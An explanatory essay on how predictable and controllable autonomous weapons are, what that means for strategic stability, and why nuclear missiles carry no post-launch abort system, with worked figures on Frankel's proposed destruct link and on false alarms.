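# Predictability and Controllability in Autonomous Weapons and Their Effect on Strategic Stability

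## What do predictability, controllability and strategic stability mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the usual definition includes landmines and missiles that home on radar signals, both of which armies have used for decades. Newer weapons carry software that has learned from data to recognise targets, which lets them search for more kinds of target in more places but makes their behaviour harder to predict. Designers of any of these weapons, or of ordinary missiles, can either build a weapon whose course nobody can alter after launch or give an operator the means to redirect it, abort its attack or call it back.

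Diplomats now discuss the predictability and controllability of autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular arms, met in Geneva and gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that they had not ordered negotiations on a binding treaty and urged a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such a ban would require some agreement on what "unpredictable" means. Strategic stability, a concept from nuclear strategy, concerns the reasons rival states have to start or escalate a war. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about their effect on strategic stability.

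### Predictability, reliability and controllability

Predictability is how precisely the people who launch a weapon can foresee what it will do, where, when and to whom. A weapon can be more predictable in some of these respects than in others. The CAPTOR, a mine that the United States fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water, listened for submarines with its own sonar and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile one. According to the history of such weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, the navy knew in advance where the mine was and that it would ignore surface ships. Nobody could know when it would fire, or at which submarine.

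Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pairs predictability with understandability. Military AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. A system can have one of these properties without the other. Engineers may forecast a system's behavior well from thousands of trials without being able to explain it, or they may understand a system completely and still fail to forecast its behavior because they do not know what it will encounter.

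Predictability is different from reliability, which is how often a weapon performs its intended function. If one in five old shells fails to explode, the shells are unreliable, but a gunner can still predict with fair confidence that about 80 of every 100 will explode and that nearly all of them will land in a known zone. Software that identifies tanks correctly in 98 of 100 desert trials is reliable in the desert, but those trials don't show how it will perform in snow or among tractors. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists predictability and reliability as separate dimensions. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* describes how AI systems often behave predictably in simulated operations but produce unexpected results in the field, where they meet deception, unforeseen inputs and changing conditions.

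Whether an autonomous weapon has failed depends on how people define its intended function. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American armed forces, defines "failure" to include problems caused by jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as mechanical breakdowns. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A weapon can cause an unintended engagement even when every part of it works. If its software matches a civilian lorry to an entry in its library of approved targets and the weapon attacks, an engineer who defined the function as "attack whatever matches the library" will record a success.

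Controllability is the operator's power to change, suspend or end a weapon's action after launch or activation. It normally requires a data link, which lets the operator communicate with the weapon in flight, and equipment on board that can carry out the operator's commands. That equipment may steer the weapon to a new target, disarm the warhead or destroy the weapon in the air. These are separate capabilities, so an operator who can abort an attack may not be able to redirect it. CNAS notes that a data link adds expense and new operational vulnerabilities. An enemy can, for instance, jam the link or try to send its own commands.

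### Four combinations

Predictability and controllability vary independently, so a weapon can have both, either or neither.

| | Operator cannot intervene after launch | Operator can intervene after launch |
|---|---|---|
| **More predictable** | Ballistic missile: flies a known arc to a target that its crew chose before launch | Cruise missile with a data link: flies a programmed route to a chosen target, unless the operator sends a change |
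| **Less predictable** | Drifting mine, or a loitering munition without a link: strikes whatever meets its trigger, at an unknown place and time | AI-guided drone with a data link: proposes or picks targets by learned recognition, and the operator can call it off |

A ballistic missile burns its motors for a few minutes and then coasts, so gravity and its speed at burnout largely determine where the warhead lands. Its crew can calculate the point and time of impact, but on a typical missile they can't change either. A cruise missile is powered throughout its flight and can turn at any moment, so it is well suited to a communications link that lets an operator redirect it. If the operator sends no commands, the missile follows its programmed plan.

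An operator launching an AI-guided drone is less able to predict what it will do. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) traces unpredictable outcomes to the quality, availability and biases of the data behind military AI, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. A communications link to the operator can partly compensate. Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

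A drifting mine can sink any ship that touches it, wherever the current has carried it. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. If it has no radio link, its operators learn what it attacked only afterwards, if at all. Ukrainian intelligence has described one such weapon, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it reportedly uses AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. That account comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and nobody outside Russia can easily check how the drone's software chooses targets.

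The table's cells mark the ends of two scales, predictability and controllability, and designers can move a weapon along either. An anchored mine is more predictable than a drifting one because its owners at least know where it is. The CAPTOR mine was more predictable still because it ignored surface ships. A weapon can also become less controllable during a mission. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, human pilots selected the targets for the quadcopters, but the software could adjust the flight path after the radio signal dropped. A quadcopter that lost its signal was no longer controllable, so it no longer belonged in the right-hand column of the table.

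### Path and target, operator and adversary

A weapon can have a predictable path without having a predictable target. A ballistic missile has both. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never fired in combat, had a predictable path but a less certain target. The launching crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship at an estimated range. If the missile found nothing at the end of that run, it used radar to search the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch, which put any other vessel that had entered the area at some risk.

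The CBU-105 is a bomb that the United States used in Iraq in 2003. It glides to a group of armoured vehicles that a human has selected and releases 40 submunitions, each of which picks its own vehicle. CNAS puts the best area of attack at 1,500 by 500 feet, or about seven hectares. The aircrew can foresee the place, the time and the group of vehicles, but not which vehicle each submunition will hit, and they usually have no reason to care.

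Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Friendly submarine crews would have known where the CAPTOR minefields were and kept away, while Soviet crews would have had to guess. A missile that weaves along a programmed course is predictable to the people who wrote the program but hard for a defender to intercept. A data link widens the difference, because the operator may change the target at any time and the adversary cannot foresee the change. But an enemy who has learned which decoy triggers a recognition system may predict the weapon's next move better than its owner can.

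Operators want to predict what their own weapon will do, and they usually want the enemy to be unable to. But in a crisis, a rival that cannot tell where a weapon is heading may assume the worst, so unpredictability that helps in battle can be dangerous between nuclear powers.

### How limits before launch narrow a weapon's behaviour

A link is only one way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. Take a drone that flies at 100 km/h for two hours and then dives on a target. With no restriction, it could strike anywhere within 200 km of its launch point:

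area = π × 200² ≈ 125,700 square km

That is slightly less than the area of England. If the software confines the drone to within 10 km of the launch point, the sum becomes:

area = π × 10² ≈ 314 square km

Area grows with the square of the radius, so a boundary 20 times closer leaves an area 400 times smaller. A time limit also reduces the area by shortening the radius. If the drone must end its mission after 15 minutes, it can reach 25 km, and the area is about 1,960 square km. Neither limit requires contact with the drone after launch.

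Confining a drone to a small circle may barely reduce the number of objects it examines. If its camera scans a strip 1 km wide, it covers at most 200 square km in 200 km of flight, with or without a boundary. The boundary helps because the commander's staff can check a circle of 314 square km for villages, hospitals and friendly units shortly before launch, which they could not do for an area the size of England. But the boundary may fail if an enemy interferes with the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position.

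After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States built a weapon on this principle to hunt mobile missile launchers, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), and then declined to use it. LOCAAS had no data link. It could fly out 70 miles (about 113 km), search a box of 62 square miles (about 160 square km, half the area of the small circle above) and destroy any object whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that defence officials still judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. Area and time compound each other because the longer the weapon searches, the more vehicles can enter the box after the commander last looked at it.

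Three limits set before launch can make an unlinked weapon more predictable: where it may search, for how long, and what it may attack. The LOCAAS had all three and still failed to satisfy its sponsors, which suggests that for a weapon searching populated land, how tight the limits are matters more than whether they exist. The CAPTOR, unlike the LOCAAS, entered service, and CNAS rates its risk of unintended engagements as extremely low, partly because there were no civilian objects under the sea for it to attack.

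### Levels of autonomy

The United States classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time the shot and home in by itself. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself after activation, so CNAS distinguishes the two types by whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and halt an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis can operate this way when missiles arrive too fast for people to approve each shot.

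Scholars and campaigners more often speak of a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon performs a step and waits for a person before continuing. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

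| Class | Who selects the target? | Can the operator stop it after activation? | Usual phrase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Only if the design allows it | In the loop | Heat-seeking missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon | Yes | On the loop | Patriot in its automatic mode |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | No | Out of the loop | LOCAAS |

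A weapon's level of autonomy indicates who picks the target, but not whether anyone can intervene afterwards, which matters most for controllability. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. A Patriot battery in automatic mode has more autonomy than such a missile but is easier to stop.

Delay can also blur the classes. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft saw it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If they drove at 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen, which is again an area of 314 square km. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks across that area and still count as semi-autonomous. The formation the operator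 selected no longer exists, and the weapon's targets are less predictable than they were when the operator approved the attack.

A weapon's class depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. The Altius could attack without approval, but Anduril reportedly requires an operator's consent. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. Lundgren and Wood would treat autonomy as a sliding scale that applies separately to each function, from finding a target to engaging it and assessing the result. A weapon that autonomously tracks a target a human has found raises fewer worries than one that autonomously finds a target for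 a human to track.

Some definitions require much more than independent targeting. A former British definition covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the government to say that it had no autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard require that a weapon can change its own internal states, and add that it may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that learns in use could not pass the testing that the law of war requires, because nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. Including such learning in the definition would therefore make all autonomous weapons illegal by definition. A definition should not settle the question of legality, but the objection seems too strong against Taddeo and Blanchard. Their definition makes the ability to rewrite rules optional, and even a homing missile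 changes its internal states when it updates its estimate of the target's position. Weapons that learn in the field are a small and unusually unpredictable subclass, which Lundgren and Wood think worth banning in advance.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have no incentive to strike first or to escalate towards nuclear use. In its narrowest sense, it means only first-strike stability, in which potential adversaries feel no pressure to launch a preventive attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz calls this the essence of the concept.

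Strategic stability depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them. If the remaining ten can do damage that no attacker would accept, the attacker gains nothing by going first, and the defender can wait to see whether an alarm is real. Now suppose better sensors let the attacker destroy 99. The surviving missile might malfunction, or missile defences might stop it, so the attacker may begin to think that a first strike would be worthwhile. The defender can make the same calculation and therefore has a reason to fire at the first report of an attack (launch on warning) or even earlier, and the attacker knows this too.

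Horowitz argues that how states use AI will depend largely on their confidence in these forces. The more secure a government feels about its ability to retaliate, he argues, the less likely it is to automate nuclear decisions in dangerous ways. He concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to test this empirically.

Under the broadest definition of strategic stability, any war between nuclear powers counts as instability. Other definitions fall between this and the narrowest. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the collection in which Horowitz's essay appears, requires that rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict, which allows for conventional fighting. Horowitz's working definition requires that states perceive a stable balance of power and that no war starts or escalates unless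 someone intends it.

Whether a particular event counts as a failure of strategic stability depends on the definition. If two nuclear powers fight a limited conventional war and neither is tempted to use nuclear weapons, stability has survived in the narrow sense but failed in the broadest. If an unsupervised patrol boat sinks a rival's warship by mistake and fighting follows, stability fails immediately under Horowitz's definition, because nobody chose the war. In the narrow sense, it fails only if the fighting begins to threaten a state's nuclear forces.

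Different senses of strategic stability can conflict. When both sides trust that nuclear war will not happen, smaller wars can look safer to start, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. The introduction to the collection offers the paradox as one reading of the war in Ukraine, where Russia and the Western states that arm Ukraine have done each other serious harm while avoiding nuclear escalation.

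All of these definitions refer to incentives, so they assume that leaders can weigh them. The same introduction questions this assumption, citing research in psychology showing that people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. It also predicts that new military technologies will shorten the time available in a crisis. On that view, a government may strike first because it believes its forces are about to be destroyed, even when they are safe.

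## Why can nuclear missiles not be called back, and would it be safer if they could?

A government that fires nuclear missiles on a false alarm cannot call them back. Once an American ballistic missile has left its silo or submarine, nobody can turn it round, disarm it or destroy it by remote command. Engineers worked out how to destroy missiles remotely long ago. The US Air Force regularly flies test missiles that it could destroy by radio, but it leaves out the equipment for this when it fits a nuclear warhead.

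### Why armed missiles carry no destruct system

The US Air Force tests its Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) by firing it with dummy warheads from the California coast into the Pacific. Each stage of the test missile carries an explosive charge along its side. If the missile veers off course while its engines are burning, a safety officer sends a command that sets off the charge, which splits the stage open, and the missile falls into the sea (von Hippel, 2024, *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*). A safety officer used such a system to destroy the boosters of the space shuttle Challenger after the 1986 accident, and another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II submarine missile on a test flight (Frankel, 1990, *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*).

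Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's land-based missiles and bombers during the Cold War, refused to put the device on operational missiles. It feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to set off the charges and destroy the whole force in mid-flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), an IEEE Spectrum article, takes this account from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. The article also cites General Thomas Power, an early SAC commander, who thought that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let informed enemy agents turn the weapons into duds.

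Power worried that a stolen destruct code could disable hundreds of missiles at once, and that their owner might learn of the theft only when they blew up on the way to their targets. He thought this was worse than ordinary unreliability, because a faulty gyroscope disables only one missile and planners can allow for a certain number of such failures. Even an enemy that wrongly believed it had the codes might be tempted to attack.

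SAC could recall its bombers by radio during their flights of many hours. A declassified White House planning study from around 1960, released by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group, counted recall as an important advantage of bombers. Its drafters doubted that American doctrine would ever allow "irrecallable" missiles to be launched on a warning alone. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, describes the later alert procedure, in which bombers would take off to avoid being destroyed on the ground and deliver their weapons only after a further order. If communications failed, the bombers would not attack, whereas a missile already in flight would keep going.

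Bombers on high alert posed other dangers. The United States kept armed bombers in the air around the clock from 1961 until 1968, when it stopped after several accidents. In the last, a bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium around the wreck, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. Bombers have been off alert since 1991 and would need up to 24 hours to take off. They can be called back only until they release their weapons, because a nuclear cruise missile has no abort system either.

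In the Accidents Agreement of 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Under Article 2, the country whose weapon was involved must also make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for evidence that the United States had prepared to do this for a missile in flight. He searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and questioned former officials, but found no equipment for the purpose and no official study of it.

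He regarded this as neglect of a treaty duty. Article 2 requires effort rather than equipment, so a state with no means of destroying a missile could say that it had done all it could. It also covers only accidental and unauthorised launches, so it does not apply if a president orders an attack by mistake.

Outsiders know much less about Russian missiles. The National Security Archive describes Soviet nuclear strategy as largely undocumented. In 1997 the physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing adviser to American governments, urged Washington to pay for post-launch controls on Russian missiles, so he presumably believed they had none. He also thought that Russian warheads lacked the built-in locks of American ones (Garwin, 1997, *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*). Russia could still have a destruct system that it has kept secret.

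Other nuclear states have relied on keeping their weapons less ready to launch. About a decade ago, the Union of Concerned Scientists reported that Britain and France kept their submarine missiles at lower alert than the United States and Russia did, and that China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan stored warheads apart from missiles. China has since built hundreds of new silos, and the US Defense Department believes that China is moving towards launching on warning. Storing warheads separately makes a hasty launch nearly impossible, but it doesn't let anyone control a missile after launch.

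### Launch on warning and false alarms

An abort system would matter most to a government that plans to launch on warning, before enemy warheads have landed and the attack is certain. The American military calls its version "launch under attack", arguing that several independent sensors must confirm the attack first. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the term misleading, because nobody can be sure of a nuclear attack until a weapon explodes.

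American officials took two decades to accept launch on warning. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy, was reportedly furious when a general cited it as a reason to buy a new satellite system. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst found that half the initial reports from one new radar network were false. But Soviet missiles seemed to be growing accurate enough to destroy American silos, and on 1 October 1979 planners added an option to fire the Minuteman force under attack. A week later William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" to justify the option and that many of the targets would be empty Soviet silos. On 9 November, NORAD, the North American air defence command, received a false warning of a Soviet attack.

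The option survived, and von Hippel notes that it still applies to the Minuteman force. Its defenders argue that the Soviet Union could not count on destroying American missiles that might launch before its warheads arrived. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, similarly argues that an adversary today might use thousands of warheads on empty silos and then face the American response.

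This leaves the president very little time. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American sensors would detect a launch within three minutes, crews would have another three or four to decide whether the alarm was genuine, and senior officers would then brief the president in a minute or less. The organisation estimates that the president would have at most 12 minutes to choose, and probably much less. In two serious false alarms, the crews took eight minutes to cancel the warning, and their superiors dismissed them for being slow.

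Missile crews take no part in that judgement. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a night during the Cold War when he was a launch officer in Montana and the Pentagon told him to prepare to fire. He and his crewmate took the keys and codes from their safe and strapped themselves into their chairs, ready to launch dozens of missiles.

The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite network reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The system rated the report as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

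Allen and Levin go further than the evidence when they write that Petrov saved the world, and that the Soviet Union would have retaliated if he had obeyed his training. Petrov's task was to report, and others would have decided whether to launch. Historians also disagree about whether the Soviet Union was prepared to launch on warning. Blair thought that the practice became central to Soviet planning as warning systems improved, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture. If Podvig is right, and the false alarm had been passed up the chain in 1983, officials would probably have waited for explosions and launched nothing when none came.

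In January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from off the coast of Norway, a Russian early-warning radar detected it, and Russian officials began to consider whether to retaliate, according to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

A mistaken launch of this kind starts with a genuine order from a leader who has been misled. A launch can also happen without such an order, if a machine fails or someone in the chain of command acts alone. In January 1984, operators at an American base received a message that a Minuteman III with three nuclear warheads was entering its launch sequence by itself, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid to hold it down. The officer in charge later denied that the danger had been real, but War on the Rocks' *Launch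 Under Attack* points out that the truck procedure existed because someone had thought the risk worth guarding against.

### How Frankel's abort system would work

In an article in *International Security* in the winter of 1979–80, Garwin had raised the idea of destroying missiles after launch and defended launch under attack as a way to protect the Minuteman force. Frankel worked out a full system, which he called a "destructive action link" after the permissive action links that lock a nuclear weapon until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, though not to the navy's weapons, which still depended on human procedures in 1990.

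The system must detect a launch before a country can abort it. Sensors near each silo would report an ICBM's departure, and early-warning satellites would independently detect the heat of its exhaust. The satellites would also detect missiles launched from submarines. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for the satellites to detect, so Frankel proposed putting a small transmitter on each one to report its launch by satellite. A cruise missile may fly for hours, so the transmitter could wait until its signal would no longer reveal the launching ship's position.

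Frankel held that only people with authority to order a launch could declare one unauthorised, so the president or a lawful successor would decide whether to abort. If a president delegated launch authority in a crisis, the power to abort would have to pass to the same level. Below that level, the officers who can launch a missile must not control its destruction, or a rogue crew could fire and then refuse to abort.

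The abort order itself would be a random number, 32 binary digits long, matching one stored in the missile. Two or three satellites in high orbit, turning with the earth, could relay it along most flight paths. Frankel allowed for 50 different codes, each sent six times within ten minutes. That makes 9,600 digits, and he left nine-tenths of the time silent, so the transmitter would have 60 seconds in which to send them:

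9,600 ÷ 60 = 160 digits per second

A receiver picks up a certain amount of random noise, which rises with its temperature and with the message rate. At 160 digits per second and 27°C, the noise comes to about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. Frankel wanted the transmitted signal to allow for 100 times that, which leaves a wide margin for losses. The satellite sits 42,000 km from the earth's centre, its dish concentrates the beam 158 times, and the missile's small antenna catches the signal over an effective area of about 0.0008 square metres:

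power = 100 × 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 4π × (4.2 × 10⁷)² ÷ (158 × 0.0008) ≈ 12 watts

An LED light bulb draws about as much power. The expense would come from the satellites and from fitting an antenna and receiver to every re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere.

The target country also needs to know that the missile has been disabled. The cheapest method would be to disarm the warhead silently, but Frankel rejected relying on this alone because the threatened government would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. He wanted the launching country to send the missile's time, position and path over a hotline so that the other side could watch on its radars or satellites as the weapon broke up. He preferred to destroy the missile at the top of its arc, far above the earth, which would also give the president time to decide. A cruise missile could instead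 disarm itself, turn towards the open sea and climb to where radar could follow it.

His last component is a "disable code". Once a government had irrevocably decided on war, it could send this second code to its missiles to shut down the destruct equipment permanently. An enemy who had stolen the destruct codes could then no longer use them.

### Could an enemy trigger the system?

Guessing the code would be hopeless. A 32-digit binary number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and Frankel would have the missile accept only a limited number of attempts. With 100 attempts the chance of success is:

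100 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.000000023, or about 2 in 100 million

Frankel said only that the chance of an enemy guessing the code was far below one in a million. He did not count the added protection of the slow radio channel. At 160 digits per second, an enemy transmitting continuously for ten minutes could send 3,000 codes, so the risk would be about 7 in 10 million even if the missile allowed unlimited attempts. A longer code would reduce the risk further with little drawback.

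Interception is harder to rule out, because the owner must change the codes from time to time and send the new ones to the control centre. Frankel's solution is an encryption method called the one-time pad. Suppose the new code is 011010 and both ends already hold the secret key 110110. The sender compares the two digit by digit, writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and transmits 010011. The control centre compares this with the key in the same way and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the new code from the transmission, provided nobody copies the key or uses it twice.

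The remaining risk is that someone with access copies the keys. Frankel argued that a spy at one missile field could compromise only a small part of the force, and that splitting the codes among several centres would force an enemy to penetrate more than one. The risk grows nearer the top of the chain of command, because the president needs access to all the codes. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, told Frankel that the president "would want to be told that there is no risk", which no engineer can promise. Von Hippel thinks the risk could be made infinitesimal. That may be true of the mathematics, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance of a traitor.

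The disable code was supposed to meet Bundy's standard, and it does for a deliberate attack. But Frankel specified that a government launching on warning should not send it, because the abort system exists to let leaders change their minds. For about 20 minutes, the missiles could then be destroyed by anyone with the destruct codes. If the warning were correct, the attacker would be the country most likely to have stolen those codes. So the disable code gives no protection in the situation where a president would most want the power to abort, and SAC's old objection still applies there.

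Jamming is a serious problem for conventional weapons with data links, but it matters less for an abort system because the target country wants the abort message to get through.

Frankel found retired submarine commanders "implacably opposed" to permissive locks, which could stop them from firing. They were also very uncomfortable with destruct systems, which add complexity and a new way for the missile to fail. When he pressed them to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct system because it did not limit the captain's power to fire.

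Their fear about reliability looks manageable. In the 1960s the Air Force assigned an average of 1.67 Minuteman missiles to each target to allow for expected failures, according to the National Security Archive. If a faulty destruct system wrongly blew up one missile in 100, which would be poor engineering, planners could compensate by raising the average to about 1.69. Extra missiles would not help if an enemy stole the codes and could destroy all of them.

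### Would leaders launch more readily?

The main argument for an abort system is that it would give leaders more time to find out whether an attack was real. Frankel estimated that they would gain about 20 minutes while the missiles were in flight. Suppose that sensors report a Russian launch at noon, with the warheads expected to land at 12:30. The president orders a launch, and the American missiles leave at 12:20, due to arrive at 12:50. When nothing explodes at 12:30, the president knows that the alarm was false and has almost 20 minutes to destroy the missiles. Today, the president could only telephone Moscow.

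The Russian government would be in a much worse position. From 12:20 its sensors would show a real American attack, and it would have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning. If Washington aborted at 12:31, Russian officials would have watched the missiles for 11 minutes and would have only a few minutes left to be persuaded that the danger had passed. Garwin noted in 1997 that Russia's warning system was weaker than the Soviet one had been, so Moscow might have trouble confirming that the missiles were gone. Russia might still launch, even if the abort came in time to save every Russian city.

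A president who could abort might also be quicker to launch. Frankel acknowledged the fear that leaders would "play chicken" with missiles in flight, but answered that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggested they would. No leader in those years had an abort system, however, so that history cannot show how a leader with one would behave. Frankel also argued that an abort system would strengthen deterrence, because an enemy who doubted that any president would launch on warning would find the threat more believable. This is hard to reconcile with his first answer, because an enemy should find the threat more believable only if presidents are in fact more likely to launch when sensors report an attack, and some of those reports will be false.

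How much extra willingness the system can afford depends on how well it works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president who cannot abort would launch on 2% of the false alarms that reach the White House, and that a president who can abort would launch on 10%. Over 100 false alarms, the first launches twice and the second ten times. Aborts must undo eight of the ten launches just to bring the number of disasters back to two:

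break-even success rate = 1 − (2% ÷ 10%) = 80%

The system reduces the danger if aborts succeed more than 80% of the time and increases it if they succeed less often. The table varies the second figure and keeps the first at 2%. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of launching on a false alarm, with an abort system | Share of launches that aborts must undo to break even |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0% |
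| 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |

If the option to abort doesn't make leaders any readier to launch, even an unreliable system reduces the danger of a false alarm. An abort succeeds only if it stops every missile and the other side holds its fire. Stopping every missile gets much harder as the number launched grows. The United States keeps about 400 ICBMs ready to launch. If all were launched and the destruct signal had an independent 99% chance of working on each, about four would still get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 400 would be under 2%. For an 80% chance of stopping them all, the signal would have to work about 99.94% of the time on each missile. For a launch of ten missiles, about 98% would be enough.

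No experiment has measured how much readier presidents would be to launch if missiles could be aborted, and presidents have hardly practised the decision. *The Author Responds* (von Hippel, 2024), a reply to Costlow, mentions a 1977 exercise with Jimmy Carter as perhaps the only time a president has rehearsed launching on warning. Assuming that leaders would stay as cautious with an abort system would therefore be a guess, and a dangerous one, because the system's benefit depends on their caution.

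### Accidental launches, and the missile India fired into Pakistan

The trade-off disappears when a launch is accidental or unauthorized. The president's ability to abort does not make a computer fault or a launch by a rogue officer more likely, so the system's only drawback is the risk of sabotage and malfunction. There may also be only one or a few missiles to stop.

On 9 March 2022, during maintenance, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which crossed into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 km from the border. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military, which said it had tracked the missile, put the whole flight at under seven minutes. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. In August the air force dismissed three officers after concluding that they had departed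 from standard procedures.

It is unclear whether anyone could have destroyed the missile in flight. Pakistan's foreign ministry asked India whether it had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why this had failed. India's defence minister told parliament that the country's missile system was safe but did not answer the question. The manufacturer describes the BrahMos as a "fire and forget" weapon, which suggests that its crew has no routine means of redirecting it. But a destruct receiver can be separate from the guidance system, as it is on test missiles, so the missile might still have had one.

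If there had been such a receiver, the launch crew would have had to use it themselves. Frankel's chain of detection, presidential decision and satellite relay was meant for ICBMs, which fly for half an hour, and cruise missiles, which fly for hours. The BrahMos was over Pakistan within about three minutes. But its crew knew at once that nobody had ordered a launch, so they did not have to judge whether it was intended, and a safety officer like those who supervise missile tests could have acted before the missile crossed the border.

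India could also have warned Pakistan by telephone. Frankel's system includes immediate notice to the target, which requires no satellites or new warheads. Pakistan complained that India had not told it promptly, but still held its fire, perhaps partly because a single missile flying towards no obvious target in peacetime looked more like an accident than an attack. That conclusion would have been harder to reach in a crisis.

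### Proposals since the Cold War

Under Frankel's design, a missile flies on unless its owner tells it to stop. In a 1997 paper, Garwin instead suggested that submarine missiles should destroy themselves after launch unless the national command had sent an authorisation code. The code would go to the submarine before launch, so the missile would need no radio link. Russia would be notified whenever the United States sent a code, through hardware the two countries had agreed on. A rogue crew's missiles would destroy themselves, and as long as no code had been sent, Russia could assume that any alarm about American submarines was false.

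Under Garwin's scheme, a communications failure would make the owner lose its missiles, whereas in Frankel's design it would let them destroy the target's city. Military planners would resist this change, and a state that expected an attack on its command centres would have good reason to. Garwin's scheme also wouldn't stop a strike ordered by a president who had been misled, because that president would send the code. He offered it as one of several ideas that deserved study, another of which was sharing American satellite data with Russia.

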